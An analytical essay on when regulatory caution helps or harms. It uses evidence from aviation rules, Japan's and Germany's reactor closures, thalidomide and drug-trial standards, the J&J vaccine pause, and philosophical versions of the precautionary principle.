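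*Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) reported that European aviation regulators were issuing more than 200 new policies, rules and guidance documents a year and never withdrawing the old ones. Few people knew which of them made flying safer. Over the same period, the rate of catastrophic accidents stayed at about one in a million. The added rules seem to have brought diminishing returns rather than a spiral of more rules and more accidents, although better aircraft and engines could have hidden some harm from the rules.

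The long-term record is even harder to reconcile with a general law that caution backfires. Amalberti and colleagues credit the safety of airlines largely to constraints, such as limits on which aircraft a pilot may fly and in what weather. These constraints cause delays and cancellations for passengers. Mountaineers face no such constraints, and among those who had climbed more than three of the Himalayan peaks above 8,000 metres, the risk of death was more than 1 in 30. Amalberti and colleagues want aviation to simplify its rules, but they think medicine needs more standard procedures and less freedom for individual doctors.

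They also compare industries like aviation with *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous, fast-changing work but have fewer accidents than expected. Aircraft carriers are a standard example.

| | Ultra-safe systems | High-reliability organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Airlines, nuclear power, anaesthesia for healthy patients | Military systems, chemical production, intensive care |
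| Priority | Safety comes first | The work has to go on, as safely as possible |
| How people work | They follow standard procedures | They defer to whoever knows most about the problem |
| Who watches for errors | The team and outside supervisors | Team members watch one another |
| Catastrophic accidents | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 exposures | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 exposures |

The systems with more rules have fewer accidents, but they also work in easier conditions. An airline can cancel a flight in a storm, while an intensive care unit can't send its sickest patients away. The comparison therefore doesn't show that intensive care would become as safe as flying if it adopted as many rules. Researchers also disagree about which methods reduced accidents. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) attributes much of aviation's improvement to designing the system as a whole, and contrasts this with the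 practices of high-reliability organisations.

Heavy rules still have drawbacks in aviation. Pilots who follow procedures on routine flights get little practice in dealing with anything else. In 1995 an Airbus A310 crashed after take-off from Bucharest, and another nearly crashed on its approach to Paris. Both inquiries criticised the lack of training in flying by hand. According to Amalberti, the authorities refused to restore this training for fear of encouraging pilots to depart from procedure, and preferred better warnings and more automation. Even a very rule-bound industry can correct this kind of mistake, though. In the past decade American and European regulators have begun requiring airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls and other upsets.

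An organisation can also add so many rules that people stop obeying them. Amalberti (2022), in *Approaches to safety*, notes that when nobody can follow all the rules, breaking them becomes normal. A manager then can't tell a harmless shortcut from a dangerous one, because staff take both every day.

Airlines probably avoid the worst of this because their rules don't concentrate their work into fewer, larger pieces. They operate huge numbers of similar flights, so a bad procedure shows up repeatedly and usually in small ways, and the industry has spent decades building systems to monitor flights and learn from the results. The online shop's board, by contrast, turned 20 small trials into one large one. A new rule seems much more likely to start a spiral when it makes trials rarer and bigger than when it only makes each trial more orderly.

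### How strong would the loop have to be?

Even if each step in the spiral sometimes happens, errors need not keep growing. Suppose that each error leads managers to add checks, and that these checks cause *g* further errors on average, after subtracting the errors they prevent. Each of those errors leads to more checks, and so on. When *g* is between 0 and 1, the total number of errors that follow from the first, including the first itself, is

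1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

One error eventually becomes 1.25 errors if *g* is 0.2, and two if *g* is 0.5. Errors grow without limit only if *g* is 1 or more, which would mean that the response to a typical error causes at least one more. If *g* is negative, the checks prevent more errors than they cause, and there is no spiral. This has probably been true of airlines for most of their history.

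None of the research above measures *g* or follows an organisation all the way round the loop. The evidence is strongest for the middle of the loop. DORA's surveys link outside approval with slower delivery and larger releases, and a larger release is harder to diagnose because it contains more changes that could have caused a fault. The idea that people then learn less and make more errors is plausible but rests mainly on Wildavsky's reasoning and scattered examples. Managers clearly add checks after accidents, but the theory of threat and rigidity does not explain well why they would keep doing so after errors they blame on themselves.

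A company that suspects it is in such a spiral could test this by exempting a random half of its teams from its newest check for six months, while keeping the check wherever a failure would be disastrous. It should then compare the total harm from failures in the two groups. Counting failed releases instead would make teams with large, rare releases look better than they are.

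## What has it cost when regulators stopped or delayed a technology?

A company can test a check by dropping it in half its teams, but a government that shuts its nuclear reactors or tightens its drug law usually does so everywhere at once. Researchers therefore have to estimate the harm from that caution in other ways. In Japan, they compared regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts. In Germany, they modeled how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. For medicines, they have compared the years before and after a law and calculated how often good drugs fail strict trials.

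### Cold winters after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within 14 months every reactor in the country had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity, and the power companies replaced it mostly with imported gas, oil and coal, which cost more.

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) tests whether the higher prices killed people by making them heat their homes less. Households in each region could buy electricity from only one company, which needed the government's permission to raise its price. Prices had moved together before the accident, but afterwards they rose much more in some regions than in others.

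| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

The team used monthly records from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014, and allowed for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for anything that affected all the cities in the same month. A 10% price rise cut electricity use by about 3% after about two months. The delay is probably because people learn the price from their bills. Each extra hour below freezing raised a month's deaths by about 0.028%, and the effect was larger when electricity cost more.

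The death toll follows from multiplying these effects together. The cities had about 25,800 deaths a month and 237 freezing hours a year, and prices rose by an average of 5.8% a year. For small price rises, the extra share of a month's deaths for each freezing hour is about 0.00108 times the proportional rise in price, so the extra deaths per year come to about

25,800 × 237 × 0.00108 × 0.058 ≈ 380

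Neidell and colleagues calculated the deaths separately for each age group and got 320 a year, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate would mean more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. For comparison, the paper cites a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), suggested in its abstract that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

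The 4,500 figure is much less certain than it looks. Statistical error alone gives a rough 95% range of 400 to 2,200 for the 21 cities. The published total also leaves out hours between 0 and 4°C, which were about as deadly as freezing ones but in which the team found no clear effect of prices. The estimate for those hours is too imprecise to rule out zero, and it has the opposite sign. Because there were about five times as many chilly hours as freezing ones, including it would imply, implausibly, that expensive electricity saved more people on chilly days than it killed on freezing ones.

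The calculation also assumes that the reactor closures caused the whole price rise. Okinawa had no nuclear power, but its price still rose by 14%, partly because oil was expensive. If prices would have risen by 14% everywhere anyway, the closures caused only about half to two-thirds of the rise in Tokyo, Hokkaido and Kansai, and the national figure drops to roughly 2,500.

Other choices make the estimate too low. It counts only each year's price rise over the year before, so the 2012 rise adds nothing to the deaths counted for 2014. Counting the whole rise since the accident would more than double the total, unless people adapted by insulating their homes or buying other heaters. The estimate also leaves out deaths from the smoke produced by burning more fossil fuel. An American study by Chirakijja, Jayachandran and Ong, which the paper cites, found that cheaper heating reduced winter deaths,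 so it is believable that higher prices increased them, but the size of the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### What did closing the reactors prevent?

Closing the other reactors could only prevent a future accident, so the deaths from high prices should be compared with the deaths such an accident might cause, not with those from Fukushima. The Fukushima deaths had already happened, during an evacuation that was itself a precaution.

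As with acting on a warning, closing reactors is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an accident is greater than *C* / *L*, where *C* is the yearly cost of closure and *L* is the loss from an accident. Japan's trade ministry put the cost of replacing nuclear power at about 3.1 trillion yen a year, and by 2023 the government's estimate of what the Fukushima accident cost had reached 23.4 trillion yen. The ratio is 13%, so closing all the reactors would be worthwhile if Japan could otherwise expect an accident of that size every seven or eight years. Japan had had one in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power. If one counts only deaths and accepts the figure of 4,500 over four years, the threshold is above 80% a year.

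Supporters of closure can answer that Fukushima could have been worse. While the plant was still out of control, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a scenario for the prime minister in which people as far as 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have had to leave. If a future accident cost ten times as much as Fukushima, the threshold would fall to 1.3% a year, or one accident in 75 years. An accident that bad should be rarer than one like Fukushima, but nobody can say with confidence how much rarer.

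There was also a good case for stopping the reactors temporarily. In the spring of 2011 nobody knew how many other plants had the same weakness, and the agency that should have known had just lost the public's trust. A new regulator took over in 2012 and introduced stricter rules in July 2013. By then officials had a way to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, so keeping nearly all of them shut for years afterwards is harder to justify.

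Two of Japan's reactors ran for about a year in 2012 and 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015. By the end of 2025, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima Daiichi accident were back in service. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the company's first restart since the accident.

### Coal in place of German reactors

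Germany had no accident, but it closed about half its nuclear capacity in 2011 and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what this cost. They trained a computer model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, wind and solar output, and the limits of the transmission grid (Deschenes, *Out of phase*, 2022). They then compared the model's results with and without the closed reactors running.

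Jarvis and colleagues found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even allowing for faster growth in renewables. Burning more coal puts more fine particles into the air. They put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from the higher risk of death. A 2019 working paper by the same team had estimated about $12 billion and around 1,100 additional deaths a year. The lower published cost is a reason to be cautious about the earlier death estimate.

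The estimate depends a lot on the assumed value of preventing a death. The 1,100 deaths made up over 70% of the $12 billion, or about $7.6 million each. At the £2.26 million that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses, they would come to about £2.5 billion.

The harm done by Germany's 2011 decision to close its reactors also depends on what would have happened without it. A 2002 law already required the country to give up nuclear power, and parliament had extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years only in late 2010. The closures were drastic compared with that extension, but they mostly brought forward what the 2002 law would have done anyway. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 24,000 early deaths to the phase-out by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, and a total over so many years is only right if the reactors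 would otherwise have kept running long past the dates in the 2002 law.

The risk that Germany avoided is harder to measure, but it can be estimated roughly. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had forced people out of large areas. At that rate of one accident in about 7,000 reactor-years, ten reactors, roughly the number Germany had closed by 2019, would have one about every 700 years. If it cost as much as Fukushima, around €150 billion, closing them saved an expected €0.2 billion a year.

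For the closures to break even, the expected loss from accidents would have to be about 15 to 40 times as large as that. Two accidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the top of the 95% range is only 3.6 times the observed rate. An accident could also cost much more in Germany than in Japan, since most of the fallout from Fukushima blew out to sea. If the accident rate and the cost per accident were both four times as high, the expected loss would be 16 times as large, which would justify the closures at the lowest estimate of their cost but not at the highest. Closing the plants early also means less radioactive waste, but Germany still has to store what it already had.

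Deschenes reports that in a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. People remember Chernobyl, but nobody can trace a particular heart attack to a particular coal plant. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Belgium repealed its own nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

### Thalidomide and the drugs that never arrived

Deaths from drug delays are hard to see. When a good drug arrives two years late, the people who die in the meantime seem to have died of their disease, and their families usually don't know the drug existed. Harm from an approved drug is more visible because doctors can report it, newspapers can print photographs of the patients, and politicians can ask who signed the approval. An official who worries about blame therefore has more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

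Thalidomide shows how terrible the visible error of allowing a harmful drug can be. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. At least 10,000 children around the world were born with missing or malformed limbs and other injuries, about 5,000 of them in West Germany.

In September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell thalidomide in the United States. She kept asking for better evidence, and the company never got approval. Seventeen American children are known to have been affected, mostly through samples the company had given doctors. If the drug had sold as widely as in West Germany, the number would probably have been well over 10,000.

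Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects at the start. Reports of nerve damage in adults made her suspicious of the drug, and she then asked whether it was safe in pregnancy. A general policy of demanding evidence protected people from a danger that nobody had yet identified, and the downside was a delay to one more sedative.

Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a new drug worked. This was an odd lesson, because thalidomide did work as a sedative but was unsafe. A 1938 law already required companies to show that drugs were safe, and Kelsey had used it to hold up thalidomide's approval.

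In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the new law's cost. American companies had introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Based on the size of the drug market, Peltzman concluded that the number would hardly have fallen without the law. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of his method, he then weighed what consumers gained from fewer useless drugs against what they lost from good drugs that never reached the market.

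According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a friendly profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman found that the law halved the number of new drugs without lowering the share that were ineffective. He estimated that the net cost was $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death, and that higher drug prices cost consumers another $50 million.

Other economists soon questioned the study, beginning with McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a comment in the same journal. One problem with the study is that drug companies everywhere were finding fewer drugs. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, which had no such law at the time. On those figures, American regulation explains only a twofold fall. Thalidomide itself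 may also have made companies and doctors more careful, even without a new law.

A more serious problem is that Peltzman far underestimated how much useless medicine the 1962 law removed. He inferred the number of useless drugs from what doctors prescribed, reasoning that doctors would drop a drug that didn't work. But the law also made the FDA review drugs already on sale. By 1984 it had reached decisions on most of about 3,400 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective, nearly a third. Doctors had gone on prescribing many of these for years. This doesn't show that the law's benefit outweighed the loss of other drugs.

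Peltzman's main point, that a regulator should count the absence of a drug as a harm, has held up better than his dollar estimates. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper that applies the same approach to recent decisions, found that approving vaccines quickly in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits".

### How strict should a drug trial be?

When a regulator decides on a drug, approving a useless one with side effects is a miss, and rejecting a good one is a false alarm. For nearly all diseases, the usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that chance should be to minimize overall harm to patients.

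The method needs a number for the harm of each error. In the working paper behind the article, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) took these from national statistics on disease, using a scale on which death counts as 1 and perfect health as 0. The severity of a disease is

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

For a year of American data, the formula gives a severity of 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which many men live with for years. It gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment. The harm counted is 0.07 for each patient who takes a useless drug, and the full severity of the disease for each patient who misses an effective one.

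Let *a* be the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, *b* the chance that an effective drug fails it, and *s* the severity. If half of all drugs that reach this stage work, the expected harm per patient after the trial is

½ × *a* × 0.07 + ½ × *b* × *s*

For a trial of a given size, lowering *a* raises *b*. The table applies the formula to three standards, using the working paper's best trial sizes of 1,027 patients per group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 per group for prostate cancer.

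| Chance that a useless drug passes | Harm per 1,000 patients, pancreatic cancer | Harm per 1,000 patients, prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100 | 0.9 |
| 2.5% (the usual standard) | 69 | 1.1 |
| 27.9% | 14 | 9.8 |

With the usual standard, this pancreatic cancer trial would reject about 19% of effective drugs. Relaxing the standard so that 27.9% of ineffective drugs pass would cut those rejections to about 1% and reduce total harm by four-fifths, even though many more ineffective drugs would get through. The same change would multiply the harm by nine for prostate cancer, where the best standard is about 1.2%, stricter than the usual one. The published article puts the best standard at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

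A larger trial reduces both errors but takes longer, so everyone with the disease waits longer. In the model, that delay harms pancreatic cancer patients about as much as the two errors together, so their trial should be less than half the size of the other one.

The 27.9% depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that half the drugs work. If only one in five does, and the trial stays the same size, the formula gives a best standard of about 14% for pancreatic cancer. The second is that an effective drug would remove the whole burden of the disease, so a patient who misses it loses the full 0.71. Few cancer drugs come close to that. If one drug in five worked and an effective drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best standard would be about 2.9%, close to what regulators use now.

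A more detailed version of the model avoids the second assumption. It assumes that 35% of drugs work and that an effective drug extends a dying patient's remaining life by 30%, and it counts patients over the years until a better drug appears. It still gives 26.6% for advanced pancreatic cancer, and it gives 23.3% for advanced prostate cancer, compared with about 1% to 2% for early-stage prostate cancer. So the standard should depend on the patient's prospects rather than on which disease they have.

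These figures are too sensitive to their assumptions for a regulator to adopt any one of them as is. But the ranking stays the same when the assumptions change, with looser standards for people who are about to die and have no other treatment. The FDA already does some of this informally, for example by approving cancer drugs based on trials that had no comparison group.

### Ten days without one vaccine

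On April 13, 2021, American health officials recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. About 6.8 million people had received it. Six women had developed rare blood clots in the brain together with a low platelet count, and one of them had died. The officials lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

By then they had found 15 clotting cases among about 8 million vaccinated people. All 15 were women, and three had died. The risk was about 7 per million for women aged 18 to 49 and much lower for older women. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that giving a million doses to the younger group would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid-19, and cause seven clotting cases. For all adults, it expected resuming the vaccine to prevent 600 to 1,400 deaths over six months and cause 26 to 45 clotting cases.

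Pausing injections probably prevented very few clots. If the pause stopped 3 million injections, it would have prevented about six cases and perhaps one death at the average rate. It did more good by alerting doctors to the signs of the condition. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which they feared could make this condition worse, and six of the first 12 patients with clots in the brain had received it.

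A pause can also frighten people away from vaccines. In YouGov polls for *The Economist*, the share of Americans who thought the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe fell from 52% before regulators announced the pause to 37% afterward. Use of the vaccine never recovered. Americans received 8 million doses in the roughly seven weeks before the pause and only about 11 million more in the next two years, though contamination at a factory had also cut the supply.

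Confidence in the other vaccines held up better. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked in the same week as the announcement, but by then most people who were eager for a vaccine had already had one. Wendy King and colleagues analysed a very large survey of Facebook users and found that the share of adults reluctant to be vaccinated fell from 25% in January 2021 to 17% in May. The pause may have slowed that fall a little but evidently did not reverse it.

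The pause did little harm, mainly because Americans could get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead, which together made up more than 95% of the doses given by then. The same ten-day pause would have been far more dangerous in a country where Johnson & Johnson's was the only vaccine and the hospitals were full. By March 2022 officials had confirmed 60 cases of the clots and nine deaths, and that May the FDA limited the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another.

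### Which way do regulators err?

For nuclear power, the evidence points towards too much caution. Estimates made with different methods for Japan and Germany indicate that keeping reactors shut probably caused hundreds of deaths a year in both countries, and possibly more than a thousand. Someone could still defend the closures by assuming accidents much worse than Fukushima, but should say how likely those accidents are.

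Whether caution about medicines helps or harms varies from case to case. Kelsey's caution over thalidomide was one of the most successful regulatory decisions on record. Peltzman's study makes it likely that the 1962 law kept some good drugs off the market, but it can't settle whether the law did more harm than good. The calculation of trial standards suggests that a single threshold is too strict for some patients and too lax for others, so raising or lowering it for everyone would help one group and harm the other.

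These cases turned out differently largely because of what people used instead. Germans got coal power, which kills people every year even in normal operation. Americans who missed one vaccine could get another within days, and pregnant women who went without thalidomide lost very little. A patient with pancreatic cancer whose drug fails its trial may have nothing else to try. A regulator can usually find out what the substitute is before deciding, which is easier than estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

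This evidence doesn't show the average effect of regulation as a whole. Economists tend to study decisions that look too cautious, and they can't count the patients who were spared harm because a company abandoned a dangerous drug it expected the FDA to reject. Even within these two fields, the studies mostly measure a few years of deaths and higher bills. The most frightening accidents that closures might prevent have never happened, so the calculations include only guesses about them.

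## When is heavy caution the right policy?

Nobody can reliably estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened, but governments still have to decide how much to guard against it. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting against serious possible harms before they are scientifically certain. Hardly anyone objects to the mildest of these rules, but the strictest would stop a lot of what people now do.

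### What the principle asks for

Governments adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not put off cost-effective measures just because they lack "full scientific certainty".

In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and produced a stricter version. Their *Wingspread Statement*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, called for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically".

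| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats count | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment |
| What follows | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | People should take precautions |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | No mention |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On whoever proposes the activity |

Suppose a factory wants to use a new solvent, and fish have died downstream of another factory that uses it. Under Principle 15, officials can't refuse to act merely because nobody has proved that the solvent killed the fish. They can still decline to act because a filter would cost too much or the damage would be minor. Under the Wingspread rule, the factory has to show that the solvent is safe before using it, much as drug companies must with a new medicine.

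How much the factory has to prove matters greatly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls it a misconception that the proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty, and says the proof only has to reach some threshold. The Wingspread group did not set one. By the rule of three, showing that a product harms fewer than 1 user in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users without a case of harm. Showing that it harms fewer than 1 in a million takes about 3 million, which no company could arrange before selling the product.

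The burden of proof also affects whether companies look for harm in their products. A company that must demonstrate safety before selling has a reason to pay for the research, while one that may sell until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look.

### Sunstein and the arsenic in the water

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepted weak versions of the principle as sensible. He argued that a strong version gives no guidance, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

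One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 the government was deciding whether to cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. Keeping the old limit might kill as many as 112 people a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives, so the price of each life saved was between $1.8 million and $40 million. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would dig wells with even more arsenic. A rule that forbids any policy until someone proves it won't kill people would forbid both limits.

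Even if the precautionary principle forbids everything, many people find it helpful because, Sunstein argues, they apply it only to the dangers they happen to notice. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so the side effects of a new drug worry them more than the cures they would miss. They also tend to trust what is natural and fear dangers that come easily to mind. These tendencies could help explain why Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef and the United States stricter about mad cow disease, though trade interests probably played a part too.

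### Gardiner's narrow rule

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would keep a strong principle but use it much less often. He starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is, you should choose B.

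Maximin is a poor rule for everyday decisions, and Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general. It would make someone choose a gamble that pays 7 or 6 over one that pays 15 or 5, because the first has the better worst outcome. That person would give up a chance at 8 more to avoid the risk of getting 1 less. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, therefore applies maximin only under three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that caution secures, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic.

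This avoids the paralysis. Neither arsenic limit threatens a catastrophe, and analysts had at least a range for the number of deaths, so the rule does not apply and officials can weigh the costs as usual. But critics think the conditions leave only easy cases, in which a precaution prevents a catastrophe at so little cost that nobody needs a principle to recommend it.

Gardiner replies that a sacrifice can be large in money and still matter little. If the world could avoid catastrophic climate change, and guarantee everyone a decent life, by waiting two more years for some luxury goods, people could reasonably regard the loss as unimportant, even if the goods were worth an enormous sum. This reply works for luxuries, but less well if the cost reaches people who can't spare the money. The Japanese households that heated their homes less after the reactors closed presumably cared a good deal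 about what they gave up.

It can also be unclear which option is the cautious one. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The chemical would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson scores that harm as −5 and the death of the lake as −12.

| | Only iron acetate can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
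|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst outcome is −12 rather than −17. *Minimax regret* instead compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Adding the chemical falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so adding it is the better choice under this rule. Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice, but many people who saw the lake dying would probably disagree.

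### Steel's test of consistency

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), agrees that Gardiner's rule is nearly trivial. Several decision rules would recommend the same thing in such easy cases, so those cases give little guidance for harder ones. Steel prefers an adjustable rule, under which people should take a certain precaution if a harm is of a certain kind and the evidence for it reaches a certain level. He adds two tests. *Consistency* requires that the same rule not also recommend against the precaution, and *efficiency* requires choosing the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test.

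Steel applies the rule against risking catastrophe to climate change. He counts the severe harm that warming could do to many millions of people as a catastrophe. An effective carbon tax might reduce the world's output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050, but he doesn't count that loss as a catastrophe. The rule therefore supports the tax and gives no reason to oppose it.

A rule against any policy that might kill people fails the consistency test in the arsenic case. Officials could then require stronger evidence before counting a danger, which might rule out one of the two. But this may give more weight to whichever danger scientists have studied more. Officials could also change the precaution, for example by helping small towns pay for filters so that nobody has to dig a well.

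Neil Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objected that Steel never defines "catastrophic" or "irreversible" clearly enough for anyone to apply them. He also thought Steel's approach would count the same harm two or three times, because scientists would report risks cautiously and regulators would then add caution of their own. If scientists tripled their best estimate of a risk, and regulators then demanded any precaution costing up to ten times its estimated benefit, society could pay up to 30 times what the precaution was worth. People who want a margin of safety should add it at only one stage, where others can see how large it is.

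Sunstein's objection succeeds against a rule that requires precautions against every possible harm. Gardiner and Steel avoid it only by requiring more than a possible harm to justify a precaution and by counting the dangers of the precaution itself. Their approaches are much closer to ordinary weighing of risks than "better safe than sorry" suggests.

### Why a small risk of ruin adds up

The usual rule for acting on a warning compares average losses, so it can fail badly when a single loss ends everything.

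Suppose a venture has a 1% chance of total loss on each attempt. The chance of getting through 100 attempts without a total loss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of suffering one is about 63%.

| Chance of ruin each time | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An average can hide the risk of losing everything. In one hypothetical game, many investors each start with £1,000. In every round, each has a 99% chance of gaining 5% and a 1% chance of losing everything for good. After 100 rounds they have about £48,000 each on average, but 63% of them have nothing and the other 37% have about £131,500. After 1,000 rounds the average is astronomical, but only about one investor in 23,000 has any money left. With only one investor, or one planet, the average describes an outcome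 that will almost certainly not happen.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue for heavy caution when a risk could end in ruin. They reason that someone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin because it is a one-off will find the next one just as reasonable, and will eventually be ruined. They add that ruin is permanent, so the harm is infinite and no finite benefit can make up for even a small chance of it. People also cannot wait for evidence of the danger, because it would come only from the disaster itself.

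"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" argues for using the principle rarely, only against irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. It leaves local harm to ordinary risk management. The paper treats nuclear accidents as comparatively limited and well understood, but calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops on the grounds that they could do harm worldwide.

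The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the risk staying roughly the same each time. If the first attempt carries a 1% risk and people learn enough to halve it with each later attempt, the total risk stays below 2% however many attempts they make.

The claim that ruin does infinite harm is more of a problem. Banning a crop might also have a tiny chance of contributing to ruin, perhaps by causing a famine that leads to a war. If both choices have infinite expected harm, the calculation can't rank them, and we are back to the paralysis Sunstein described. The natural solution is to choose the option with the lower chance of ruin, but that requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities. It also helps to ignore fanciful dangers. Hopster, a philosopher who has written about which dangers count as fanciful, notes that others have called this the principle's "anti-paranoia requirement".

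Farmers have grown genetically modified crops widely since the mid-1990s without a global disaster. Taleb and his co-authors would say that this proves nothing, and they are partly right, because by the rule of three, 30 safe years rule out only a yearly risk above about 10%. A better reason to doubt their conclusion is that they would need to show a credible way for a field of modified maize to cause a worldwide collapse, and the world's interconnectedness alone does not provide one. Sunstein (2024) wrote in *'We simply do not know'* that modified crops and nuclear power now "look badly out of date" as examples of where to apply maximin.

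An organisation that treats a risk as recoverable should also check that the people who bear it could recover. If the chance of losing a space shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least one loss in the programme's 135 flights was about 74%. NASA lost two shuttles. The agency recovered and learned from both accidents, but the crews died.

### What waiting is worth

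Caution can be worthwhile even when nobody faces ruin, if acting now would remove a choice that people may want later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of wild land.

Suppose a company wants to quarry a valley. The quarry would earn £10 million in its first decade and £40 million in its second, but it would permanently destroy the valley. A rare plant there has a 1 in 4 chance of yielding a medicine worth £120 million in the second decade, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Botanists will know within ten years whether it yields the medicine.

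| Choice | If the plant is useful | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry now | £50 million | £50 million | £50 million |
| Never quarry | £120 million | £0 | £30 million |
| Wait ten years, then choose | £120 million | £40 million | £60 million |

Waiting is better than quarrying now or never quarrying, even though it gives up £10 million of profit, because the owners can first learn whether the plant is useful and quarry only if it isn't. Someone who compared only the other two options would start digging.

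The advantage depends entirely on the botanists. If they learn nothing, the owners will face the same odds in ten years' time. They will then quarry the valley for £40 million, because preserving it is worth only £30 million on average, and they will have lost £10 million by waiting. The information is therefore worth £20 million, the difference between £60 million and £40 million. If the chance that the botanists find an answer is *q*, waiting is worth

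40 + 20 × *q*

in millions of pounds. That exceeds £50 million only if *q* is more than one half. Before recommending a delay, its supporters should be able to say who will study the question in the meantime and how likely they are to settle it.

According to Sunstein's later essay, the White House guidance that American regulators followed until 2023 allowed agencies to put off a decision while they gathered data, but warned that "Delaying a decision will also have costs". Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while waiting for a drug.

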